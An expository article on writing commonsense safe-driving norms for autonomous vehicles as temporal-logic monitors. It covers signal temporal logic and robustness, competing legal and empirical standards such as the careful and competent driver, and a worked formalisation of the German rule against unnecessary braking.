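# Specifying commonsense safe driving as temporal-logic monitors for autonomous vehicles

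## What a temporal-logic monitor checks, and why driving norms are hard to state

A temporal-logic monitor is a program that checks whether a system's behaviour satisfies a formula about time. The formula states what should always be true, what should eventually happen, or what should hold until something else does. Engineers developed these monitors for software and electronic circuits. Researchers have since applied them to autonomous vehicles, to check that the vehicles obey traffic law and that they drive sensibly. Checking for sensible driving has turned out to be much harder.

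A driving instructor might say "stay below 50 km/h" and "do not drive erratically". The first is easy to write as a formula because the car measures its own speed. With 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) rounded to 14 m/s, the instruction becomes "at every moment of the drive, speed is less than 14 m/s". A program can check that with one comparison per measurement.

The second instruction gives the program nothing to compare. A rule such as "never brake harder than 4 m/s²" would fail a driver who brakes hard for a child and pass one who drifts gently from lane to lane for ten minutes. A limit on lane changes would catch the drifter, but also a driver crossing several motorway lanes to reach an exit. Such patches tend to replace one error with another, either a false alarm, where the monitor flags driving that people accept, or a missed violation, where it passes driving that people reject. The instructor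 and the learner would probably agree on most cases if they saw them, but they would struggle to say beforehand which measurements should decide each case.

The *ego vehicle* is the autonomous vehicle whose behaviour is being checked. A *trace* is a time-stamped record of positions, speeds and other quantities for the ego vehicle and the traffic around it. A *predicate* is a statement that is true or false at one moment of a trace, such as "the ego vehicle is braking harder than 2 m/s²". A *specification* is the whole formula, including its predicates and thresholds, that defines acceptable behaviour. The *monitor* is the program that reads a trace and reports whether it satisfies the specification.

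Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe monitoring as reducing a recording, which may be very long and contain many variables, to a few bits or numbers. In 2004 Maler and Nickovic showed in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* how to generate the checking program automatically from the formula, so most of the difficulty is in writing the formula.

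### Three logics and a margin

Linear temporal logic (LTL) deals with the order of events. Its main operators are "always" (written G, for "globally"), "eventually" (F, for "in the future") and "until" (U). "Always p" holds if p is true now and at every later moment. "Eventually p" holds if p becomes true at some point, however distant. "p until q" holds if q does happen and p stays true up to then. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, a survey of the field, give a driving example:

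G (pedestrian on road → (slow down U pedestrian on pavement))

The arrow means "if … then", so the formula reads: at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the ego vehicle slows down until she reaches the pavement.

LTL has no clock. "Eventually the car moves off" is true of a car that sits at a green light for an hour and then goes. Metric temporal logic (MTL) fixes this by putting time limits on the operators, so that a requirement to slow down and come to a complete stop within 5 seconds becomes:

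slow down U≤5s stopped

Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the time limits and builds its predicates from real-valued signals and thresholds. The speed limit is the standard example:

G (v(t) < v_max), for t from 0 to T

Here v(t) is the ego vehicle's speed at time t, v_max is the speed limit and T is the length of the drive. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, states its speed-limit rule the same way. The three logics are not sharply separated, since an LTL formula can also contain a proposition called "speeding" that is defined elsewhere by a numerical threshold. Still, Mehdipour and colleagues found that researchers preferred STL for rules of the road. One of its main attractions is that it yields a number as well as a yes or no.

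That number, the *robustness*, measures by how much a trace satisfies or violates the formula. Suppose the formula is "speed always below 14 m/s" and the measured speeds are 12, 13.5 and 14.6 m/s. The margins are 14 − 12 = 2, 14 − 13.5 = 0.5 and 14 − 14.6 = −0.6. "Always" requires every measurement to comply, so the robustness is the smallest margin, −0.6. The minus sign means that the drive broke the rule, in this case by 0.6 m/s. For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin. "And" takes the smaller robustness of its two parts, and "not" flips the sign. With a similar rule for "until", a program can compute the robustness of any STL formula, starting with the innermost parts and working outwards.

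Small choices in the specification can change the sign of the robustness. A more recent survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), reports that McLachlan and colleagues allow a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match how the limits are enforced. With that tolerance, the threshold in the example becomes 14.7 m/s, the robustness becomes +0.1, and the same drive passes.

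Robustness also ignores how long a violation lasts. A car that touches 14.6 m/s for a tenth of a second and a car that holds 14.6 m/s for an hour both score −0.6. Chang and colleagues faced the same issue when they scored the distance a car keeps from other vehicles. Their default score uses only the worst intrusion into the required gap, and an alternative adds up all the intrusions. A drive that is slightly too close throughout scores better than a drive with one severe intrusion under the default, but it can score worse under the sum. Either method seems a fair reading of "keep your distance".

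### What "safety" means here

In formal methods, the branch of computer science these logics come from, a safety specification is any formula of the form "this undesired thing never happens". The undesired thing need not be dangerous. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification, although changing lanes is acceptable in many situations, such as before a left turn. The usual counterpart is a liveness specification, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as the car arriving.

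Engineers in industry use the word "safety" more broadly. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) explain in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that a safety-critical requirement may include meeting a deadline, reaching some state or avoiding oscillation. The sense matters when a paper reports that a vehicle is provably safe, because the proof may concern a rule about lane markings.

Temporal logic can express "Do not drive erratically" directly as a safety specification, "always not erratic", but there is still no predicate for "erratic".

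### One trace, or every possible trace

A monitor checks one trace at a time, whereas verification aims to prove that every possible behaviour of the system satisfies the specification. Verification normally requires a mathematical model of the car and everything around it, including whatever other drivers might do. Bartocci and colleagues consider complete formal verification of such physical systems "impossible, if not meaningless", because nobody has a practically exact model of the world outside the computer. Monitoring doesn't need such a model. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković treat the system as a black box that produces a finite number of behaviours, and check each of them. This catches faults but guarantees nothing about behaviours that nobody has observed.

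An *offline* monitor reads a finished recording, while an *online* monitor runs during the drive. Mehdipour and colleagues describe online monitoring as the prevalent technique in autonomous driving, because long traces take a lot of storage and an offline verdict may come too late for the car to act on it.

An online monitor checks a trace before it is complete. If the rule is "stop within 5 seconds" and the car is still slowing after three, it has neither kept the rule nor broken it, so some monitors have a third verdict, "inconclusive". Offline monitors need a convention too, because recordings stop at arbitrary points. Under the one Bartocci and colleagues adopt, "eventually" fails if the event has not happened by the end of the recording, and "always" passes if the condition has held until then. A recording that stops one second before a crash therefore satisfies "never collide".

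A monitor can also check predicted traces. In *MakSafe*, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) forecast several futures from one traffic scene and give a verdict on each. Their rule requires the ego vehicle to stay more than two seconds away from a collision with the vehicle in front. In their test case, the ego vehicle travels at 5 m/s towards the end of its lane and must continue into either a left or a right lane. From the positions and lengths they give, the car in each lane is 5.5 m ahead, bumper to bumper. The left car also moves at 5 m/s, so the gap never closes and that branch passes. The right car moves at 2 m/s, so the gap closes at 3 m/s and is gone in about 1.8 seconds, which fails the rule.

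This offers more than an ordinary monitor but much less than verification. The program assumes that surrounding cars keep their current acceleration, and Labzhaniia and colleagues state that its verdicts hold only under that assumption. If the car on the left brakes, the "safe" verdict no longer applies. A proof would have to cover that possibility and every other.

People who want to formalise informal norms have mostly tried it with monitors, mainly because a monitor only has to evaluate what actually took place. Every verification paper that Mehdipour and colleagues reviewed checked a safety specification in the narrow sense. They judged methods for verifying more complicated rules to be in their infancy, because verification has to handle a complicated rule and all the uncertainty about the world together. A norm is also rarely formalised correctly on the first attempt, and with a monitor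 one can run a draft formula over recorded drives, see what it flags, and revise it.

Some requirements can't be checked from a single trace, though. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a target in as few steps as possible. A single run is enough to check whether the robot arrived, but checking whether it took the shortest route requires comparing that run with the other possible runs. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. A rule against "unnecessary" braking seems similar, since calling braking unnecessary is a claim about what would have happened without it.

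### Where the difficulty comes from

Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019), in *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, distinguish traffic rules, which are laws that police can cite drivers for breaking, from traffic norms, which are drivers' common practices. The two can diverge. According to the paper, people typically exceed the posted speed limit by some margin to move with the flow of traffic, which is the higher-priority norm.

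They also wrote a norm down. If a traffic light has been green "for some time", and a driver is "sufficiently far" from the intersection, the driver should "not drive too slowly". In STL this becomes:

G ((light is green ∧ distance > δ ∧ time since change > τ) → speed > ν)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Each vague phrase is now a Greek letter whose value has to come from outside the logic. Sohani and colleagues found values for δ, τ and ν from 556 recorded trajectories at one intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They wanted to separate human from non-human driving, but decided against using the norms alone to do it. They argued that the list of norms would have to be complete, and that a person can break a norm and still be driving like a person.

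"Too slowly" is also a fairly lucky case, because it concerns one quantity that the car can measure. Most norms run into at least one of four difficulties:

- They contain open-textured terms, words such as "reasonable" or "unnecessary" whose application to new cases no definition settles.
- They depend on the driver's reasons, which the trace may not show.
- They depend on what other people on the road believe or expect, which no sensor measures directly.
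- They have exceptions that nobody can list in full.

The best-known open-textured term in this literature is probably the "reasonable care" that drivers owe one another. Sogokon and colleagues note that any interpretation of it has to follow a society's norms, which change. They add that driving tests solve this problem for human drivers, because the person in the passenger seat interprets the rules and acts as the monitor. Software has no one to interpret the rules for it. Even "maintain a safe distance" is unclear, as Manas and colleagues point out by asking how safe is safe.

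The cause of a violation can matter even when the measurements look clear. In one scenario that Chang and colleagues studied, several pedestrians came close to the ego vehicle. Their default ordering of the rules favoured an evasive manoeuvre, such as a lane change, to restore the clearance. Most human annotators preferred the car to hold its course, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the pedestrians having caused the violation. A formula over distances alone cannot express who closed the gap. Adding predicates for who moved towards whom might be enough in this case. When the justification depends on what the driver believed, Sogokon and colleagues suggest that one may want to reason about the system's own beliefs, which would affect the choice of logic.

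Driving norms are also hard to state when they depend on how other people interpret the vehicle's behavior. A rule about clearance from pedestrians is partly meant to avoid frightening them, but Mehdipour and colleagues note that it is not obvious which combinations of distance and approach speed would look dangerous to a pedestrian. Manas and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where a vehicle that never nudges forward might wait forever because human drivers expect some assertiveness and take its absence as an invitation to go first. But nudging forward too early is sometimes a violation.

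Manas and colleagues describe a framework that layers exceptions on base rules. For example, the base rule "do not cross a solid line" has an exception that permits crossing to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The layering lets a monitor separate justified violations from unjustified ones. But "with caution" has no precise definition, so the exception needs a predicate just as the rule did, and things other than stalled vehicles can also block a lane.

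### How far should a vehicle follow such rules?

Even if someone could write all these formulas, it would still be unclear how strictly a vehicle should obey them. Mehdipour and colleagues count traffic law, informal rules and cultural expectations of reasonable driving among the rules of the road, and they reported "no consensus on how and to what extent" autonomous vehicles should follow such specifications. They suspected that a fairly small set of building blocks could express any traffic law, but they described choosing those blocks and determining whether a set of rules is complete as open problems.

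The finding of that survey, which the journal accepted in September 2022, still seems to hold. In October 2025 Manas and colleagues wrote that most research still covered a subset of traffic rules, such as highway driving or basic signals. They described the same dilemma more concretely, writing that a vehicle that is too strict disrupts traffic or lets aggressive drivers exploit it, while one that copies human habits such as mild speeding and rolling stops breaks the law. They called this tension between lawful and natural driving "unresolved". Their question is a little narrower than the one from 2023, since it is more about law versus custom than about how to rank many rules, but nothing in their survey suggests that a consensus had formed in between. The number of proposals has grown, and they now include large language models that look up and interpret the applicable law for the vehicle,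 which Manas and colleagues regard as promising but hard to verify.

Work from 2026 mostly formalises rules about things a car can measure. Chang and colleagues gathered 19 driving objectives, by their account the most extensive collection of formalised rules so far, and all of them are defined in terms of positions, speeds, accelerations and map regions. The rule in *MakSafe* is a two-second threshold. These rules are useful, but a vehicle could satisfy all of them and still drive in a way that its passengers and nearby road users found odd.

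Anyone writing a monitor today therefore has to choose a standard before choosing a formula. The standard could be the letter of the traffic code, a court's idea of a careful driver, or how drivers on that road actually drive. The drive that reached 14.6 m/s breaks the traffic code, though it quite possibly matches how others drive on that road.

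## Deciding whose standard of driving the monitor applies

An engineer can take a standard of driving from roughly five sources: the text of traffic law, the rulings and commentaries that interpret it, the ideal driver the law describes, recordings of ordinary drivers, and the opinions of people who share the road. These sources overlap a good deal, since judges rely on the text and the ideal driver mostly obeys it. But they conflict often enough that an engineer who mixes them without noticing will build a monitor whose verdicts are hard to explain.

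### The text of traffic law

Traffic law is public and already binds human drivers. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) turned parts of the British Highway Code into automatic checks. They argue that if a vehicle satisfies every rule the law may expect a human driver to follow, its behaviour is comparable to that of human drivers and should be acceptable, "or at least legal". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*, a Chinese testing method also holds automated vehicles to the same rules as people, using 398 evaluation criteria.

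Traffic codes contain general duties as well as specific rules. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the 1968 treaty behind many national codes, requires road users to avoid behaviour likely to endanger or obstruct traffic. Article 13 requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can exercise "due and proper care", and to always adjust their speed to the road, load, weather and traffic density. Section 1 of the German traffic code (StVO) requires constant care and mutual consideration. It also forbids harming or endangering others, and obstructing or inconveniencing them more than is unavoidable in the circumstances.

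These duties cover most of what people mean by sensible driving, but they set no thresholds. To decide whether a car obstructed someone "more than unavoidable", a monitor would need information about what else the car could have done. The German code's narrower rules, against braking hard or driving slowly without good reason, also lack thresholds.

The wording of a Highway Code rule shows its legal force. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) translated the Code's junction rules into logic in *Mind the Gaps*. They explain that a capitalised MUST or MUST NOT refers to a statute, and that breaking such a rule is an offence. Most of the other rules describe what a good driver does, in phrases such as "should" or "take extra care". Ignoring a "should" is not an offence in itself, but a court may use it as evidence when deciding liability.

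Rule 171 contains a legal requirement and a piece of advice. Where a junction has a stop sign and a solid white line, drivers MUST come to a stop before crossing that line. That part is easy to write, with ¬ for "not":

G (approaching stop line → (¬cross line U stopped))

A vehicle approaching the line does not cross it until it has stopped. The rule continues: "Wait for a safe gap in the traffic before you move off." The formula needs a predicate for "safe gap", which the code does not define.

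Some "should" rules are more precise than some MUST rules. Rule 126 is advisory, yet Harper and colleagues could take thinking and braking distances straight from it. Careless driving is a criminal offence but has no numerical definition. Where the code gives no figure, the engineer has to supply one. Harper and colleagues describe a check that a vehicle has been indicating continuously before it crosses into a motorway exit lane, and they suggest five seconds as an example. They also warn that driving that passes under one country's code may fail under another's.

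### Court rulings and the reasonable person

In negligence cases, judges apply the general duties to particular drives by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Sartor and colleagues quote the classic English definition, from an 1856 case about a water company, that negligence is omitting something a reasonable man would do, or doing something a prudent and reasonable man would not.

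The reasonable person is an ideal, not the average person. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) gives the example of texting at the wheel, which the average person may occasionally do but the reasonable person would not risk. Sincere effort is not an excuse either. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it. When it burned, the court judged him by the caution of an ordinary prudent person, regardless of what he had thought best. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could hardly defend a bad manoeuvre by showing that the software had rated it the best available.

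Rulings have authority, and they show how a general duty applies to detailed facts, including excuses. But they cover an unrepresentative sample of driving. Rane points out that few disputes lead to a lawsuit and that courts decide even fewer. A car that hesitates three times at a roundabout and annoys the drivers behind it, but doesn't hit anything, will probably never come before a judge. Legal commentaries fill some of the gaps. In Germany, these reference works go through the code section by section, collecting rulings and proposing interpretations where no ruling exists. The proposals don't bind a court, and commentators write for lawyers, who can recognise a similar case.

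### The careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives without due care and attention if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The court must consider the circumstances that the driver could be expected to know about and any others that the driver actually knew about. A monitor applying this standard may therefore need a record of what the car had detected as well as a trace of positions and speeds.

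Parliament used the same ideal in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles. The minister must frame it so that authorised vehicles improve road safety in Great Britain and are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles*. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, partly because nobody had a measurable definition of a higher one. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* sets out a plan to have the accompanying secondary legislation in place by the second half of 2027. The draft's ten principles remain proposals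 until the minister issues a final statement.

Several of them are close to what a monitor would check. Vehicles should drive smoothly and stably, behave in a way that other road users understand, and be considerate around pedestrians and cyclists. They should also follow traffic law and the Highway Code. The draft makes no exception for the Code's advisory "should" rules, so how well a vehicle follows them seems to count towards its authorisation.

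The draft does not settle what "careful and competent" means. The Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, had consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. *Automated vehicles* reports that the later call for evidence produced "no clear definition", although respondents listed behaviours such as smooth control, anticipating hazards and obeying the rules.

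That turn towards behaviour matters for monitoring because a monitor could never apply a standard like "safer than the average driver" to a single drive. The standard compares accident rates, and one trace has no accident rate. The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out because early deployments would produce too little data to test it and collision figures would arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. It chose to look for behaviours that people can test before authorisation, which are at least the kind of thing a formula can describe.

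The UN rules on automated driving use the same ideal. According to UN News (2026), they require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Countries in the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the rules in June 2026, but the binding version is not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) gave parties to the relevant treaty six months to object in a notice dated 30 July, and only objections from more than one-fifth of them would stop it. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027. A parallel version covers countries outside that treaty, including the United States, China and Canada, but Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template.

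Under both versions, the vehicle must comply with traffic law, and the manufacturer must present a "safety case", a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough. Neither version gives formulas for these requirements. The law firm Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft of the non-binding version (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The draft's requirements are qualitative, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, delegates were still working on the guidance in September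 2026.

Reference drivers provide specific numbers. In UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier set of rules for automated lane keeping, one model driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising a risk, at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). But *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) notes that such models apply to critical events, such as another car cutting in or the car ahead slowing down, and leave out many everyday dilemmas. A car could therefore outperform the model driver in every emergency and still drift from side to side in its lane.

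### The examiner as a monitor

Sogokon and colleagues found a similar difficulty in aviation, where some requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do. They judged such requirements "not presently amenable to formalisation". "Careful and competent" and "reasonable care" look like requirements of the same kind.

In a human driving test, the examiner acts as the monitor and supplies one reading of reasonable care. A British candidate passes with up to 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. This rule is as exact as any monitor's, but whether a late signal counts as a fault, and how serious it is, depends on the traffic at the time and the examiner's judgement.

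Authorities in Britain and the Netherlands are trying to extend this arrangement to automated vehicles. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the examiners' assessment framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, for its work on lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one proficient enough to enter the national programme for training examiners. This is sensible for a test with a person in the car, but less useful for writing a monitor, because the definition identifies people who can recognise good driving without describing what they recognise.

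### What drivers do, and what people approve of

Anyone can measure recordings of ordinary traffic, so they avoid this problem. In *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018) worried that automated vehicles designed only for safety and efficiency would behave very differently from the cars around them. They extracted typical parameters of human driving from a large database to guide a "driving etiquette" for machines. A car that keeps the usual gaps and accelerates at the usual rate is probably easier for others to predict.

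But common driving includes bad driving. The British government gives this as a reason for preferring careful and competent drivers to average ones as the standard, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. Its draft principles allow comparisons with human drivers only if the data come from comparable places and sufficiently represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". This is a good filter, but picking out the drivers who follow the rules requires a monitor for the rules. That works for speed limits, which are already precise, but it is circular for "safe gap", because the point of the recordings was to find out what a safe gap is.

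Asking people for their opinions captures things that statutes and averages miss, such as the feeling that a car is pushy. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), a participant called the automated cars "aggressive, reckless" and the human-driven ones normal. The answers depend on who is asked. In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) consider a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its passengers could want it to stop only if a collision is imminent, while the pedestrian could want it to slow down early. The answers also depend on how the standard is explained. In workshops that the British government commissioned, people accepted "careful and competent" more readily once they understood that it was a higher standard than average driving.

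Opinion is therefore more useful for checking a finished specification than for writing one. Recordings are useful for setting the numbers once someone has decided, on other grounds, which driving to imitate.

### Can anyone fix "reasonable" in advance?

Some lawyers would object to specifying commonsense safe driving as a monitor. Rane explains that they distinguish rules from standards. "Driving in excess of 25 miles per hour is not allowed" is a rule and applies whatever the circumstances. A ban on excessively high speeds in bad weather is a standard, and someone has to judge each case. Reasonableness is deliberately a standard, because nobody can list every reasonable action in every situation beforehand. Any fixed list will therefore condemn some reasonable driving and excuse some that is unreasonable. People manage without a list because they share a rough understanding of what is reasonable,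 which Rane thinks explains why so few disputes need a court.

A car still has to act on some rule if nobody writes a specification, so refusing to write one doesn't give it a judge's discretion. Sartor and colleagues note that an automated vehicle's general rules of behaviour "have to be determined at build time", because no human makes decisions during the drive. This holds even if the driving software is a neural network for which nobody wrote any rules. Given the same inputs and internal state, the trained network will normally produce the same manoeuvre, so it follows a kind of rule, though one that nobody can read.

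The reply is convincing about the car but less so about reasonableness. A fixed specification is a prediction of what a fair judge would say, and the prediction can be wrong. If a court finds that a car drove unreasonably while satisfying its formula, the formula needs changing. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, published one such prediction, a mathematical model of reasonable care called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rules include "Do not cut-in recklessly" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken", and it exactly defines terms such as safe distance. Mobileye made specific objections possible by writing its interpretation down. Critics cited by Sogokon and colleagues objected that RSS concentrates on not causing accidents, when a driver should also avoid accidents that others cause.

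A formula can also account for some circumstances, for example by using a lower speed threshold in rain, but only those that its author thought of and the car can sense. Salem and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each choice, so that a reviewer can look for situations in which they fail. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that an adult away from the crossing will wait for the car to pass, but not that a child will. An offline monitor can also flag doubtful drives for a person to judge, but a car in the middle of a manoeuvre can't wait for a person's decision.

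### Predicting a driver and being entitled to expect something

Appeals to what other road users "expect" conflate what they predict a driver will do with what they are entitled to have the driver do. The two differ where speeding is routine. If the limit on a road is 50 km/h and most cars do 58, anyone who knows the road will predict 58. But nobody is entitled to have others drive that fast, so a driver stuck behind a car doing 50 has no legitimate complaint.

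The difference affects the formula. If the limit is 50 km/h and the surrounding traffic is moving at 58, "stay within the limit" requires a speed of at most 50, while "stay within 5 km/h of the surrounding traffic" requires between 53 and 63. No speed satisfies both, so whoever writes the monitor has to choose. The British draft is closer to the entitlement standard. It requires compliance with speed limits, calls for human comparison data from drivers who follow the rules, and describes predictable driving as behaviour that others "understand", which can include keeping to the limit even when that surprises them.

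A car driving at the speed limit makes faster drivers slow down, and the draft UN regulation addresses unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify this requirement. The proposal would allow a vehicle to use a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn, even if others must adapt their speed. The examples don't include driving at the limit, but it would be odd to treat that more harshly than the manoeuvres they do include.

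When the ego vehicle judges other people's driving, it needs to consider both what they should do and what they are likely to do. Suppose it is waiting to pull out of a side road, needs 4 seconds to clear the junction, and sees a car 60 metres away. That car would arrive in 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h, but in 3.6 seconds at 60 km/h. The ego vehicle may be entitled to expect 50 km/h, but if it can see or predict that the car will be going 60, it should wait. German courts recognise a "principle of trust", under which road users who obey the rules may generally rely on others to do the same. This reliance is much weaker towards children, and it ends when there are signs that someone won't obey the rules. A monitor that checks whether it is safe to pull out should therefore use the predicted speed, and one that assigns blame after a collision should also compare the other car's speed with the limit.

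The 5% tolerance that some researchers add to speed limits is also a prediction, based on how the police enforce the limit. A car driving at 14.6 m/s on a 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) road is still breaking the legal limit.

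## Writing a rule against braking without reason

German law forbids drivers to brake hard without good reason. A car can measure its own braking fairly accurately, but "good reason" is a typical open-textured term. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues wrote this rule and eight others for German motorways as formulas, then checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles against them. They published their predicates and parameters, so readers can trace the rule from the legal text to a verdict on a particular car and see which parts of the rule the formalization leaves out.

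They collected the relevant passages from legal sources, restated the rule in precise everyday language, defined the predicates it needed, and then combined those predicates into a formula in metric temporal logic.

### Codification and concretisation

The last two steps roughly match a distinction in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues. *Codification* means writing a rule as a formula over named predicates, and *concretisation* means defining those predicates in measurable quantities. Rizaldi and colleagues thought concretisation was harder, and their own example supports this.

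They took the German rule that an overtaking driver must return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible", and codified it as:

G (merging ↔ safe to return)

The double arrow means "exactly when". The formula is short and faithful to the text, but a monitor can't use it until someone defines "merging" and "safe to return". Rizaldi and colleagues decided that merging begins when the car touches the lane divider on its way back, and that returning is safe once a calculated distance separates it from the car it has passed.

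They then tried the monitor on an overtaking manoeuvre produced by an existing motion controller, in which a car at 16.7 m/s passed one at 11.1 m/s. The manoeuvre broke the merging rule because the car did not start merging the moment the gap became large enough. They replaced the double arrow with a single one, "if merging, then safe to return", and the manoeuvre passed. But a car that stays in the left lane for the rest of its journey also passes, so the weaker formula no longer requires merging "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues point out that a logic with time limits would help. The rule could then require merging within, say, three seconds of the gap opening.

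### From the traffic code to a checkable sentence

The braking rule comes from § 4(1) of the German traffic code, which also covers following distance. *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on checking a language model's driving decisions, translates the distance part: the gap to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Maierhofer and colleagues combined § 4(1) with Article 17 of the Vienna Convention and two passages from a legal commentary.

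They kept the second step in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. In their restatement, the ego vehicle must not brake abruptly without reason, and its braking is acceptable in three cases:

- There is no vehicle ahead, and the ego vehicle brakes no harder than a threshold.
- There is an obstacle ahead, and the ego vehicle's acceleration differs from the obstacle's by no more than a threshold.
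- The ego vehicle is closer to a vehicle ahead in its lane than the safe distance.

Braking counts as unnecessary unless the vehicle in front is also slowing down or is too close. This definition already leaves out most of the legal question, because it replaces the driver's reason for braking with a fact about the vehicle in front.

### Putting numbers in

Braking appears in a trace as negative acceleration. Maierhofer and colleagues call braking "abrupt" when acceleration falls below −2 m/s². The threshold is one of their user-defined parameters and does not come from the traffic code.

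The safe distance needs a calculation:

d_safe = v_ego² / (2 b_ego) − v_lead² / (2 b_lead) + v_ego × t_d

Here v_ego and v_lead are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead, b_ego and b_lead are their maximum decelerations, and t_d is the ego vehicle's reaction time. The first term is the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop, the second is the distance the vehicle ahead needs, and the third is how far the ego vehicle travels before it starts to brake. Mobileye's RSS also defines a safe distance, using similar quantities.

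Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The paper's parameters are 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle's hardest braking, 10.5 m/s² for the leader's, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Once braking, the ego vehicle needs 45 m to stop and the leader needs 42.9 m. The ego vehicle also travels 9 m during its reaction time. The safe distance is therefore 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11.1 m, which is very short by human standards. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 32.1 m.

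Maierhofer and colleagues give the leader slightly stronger brakes because the formula only compares where the two cars come to rest, which is not always enough to rule out a collision. If the ego vehicle is doing 30 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², while the leader is doing 20 m/s and can brake at only 5 m/s², they need 45 m and 40 m to stop, ignoring reaction time. A gap of a little over 5 m therefore looks sufficient. But the ego vehicle starts out 10 m/s faster and would hit the leader after about 0.6 seconds, long before either had stopped. It actually needs a gap of more than 10 m. Rizaldi and colleagues worked through all such cases and proved their distance checker correct in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Maierhofer and colleagues rule out these cases by assuming that the vehicle ahead can always brake harder, so they can use the simple formula.

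### The formula and a verdict

The last step is almost an anticlimax:

G ¬unnecessary braking

All of the rule's content is in the predicate. Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff observe in *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge* (2025) that all but two of the motorway rules have this form, only requiring some condition to hold at every time step.

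One of the two exceptions is the rule on following distance:

G ((vehicle ahead in lane ∧ ¬O≤3s cut-in begins) → safe distance kept)

The operator O, "once", refers to the past, so "O≤3s cut-in begins" is true if that vehicle started to cut in within the past three seconds. The ego vehicle therefore has three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle closes it. This rule needs temporal logic, but a simple loop over the measurements could check the braking rule.

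Suppose the two cars are again travelling at 30 m/s, with no other vehicle in the lane. The ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and the leader at 0.5 m/s². The difference in acceleration is −3 − (−0.5) = −2.5 m/s², which is below the threshold of −2 m/s². If the gap is 40 m, the ego vehicle has kept its safe distance of 11.1 m, none of the three cases applies, and the monitor flags the braking. If the gap is 10 m, the ego vehicle is too close, the third case applies, and the monitor allows the same braking.

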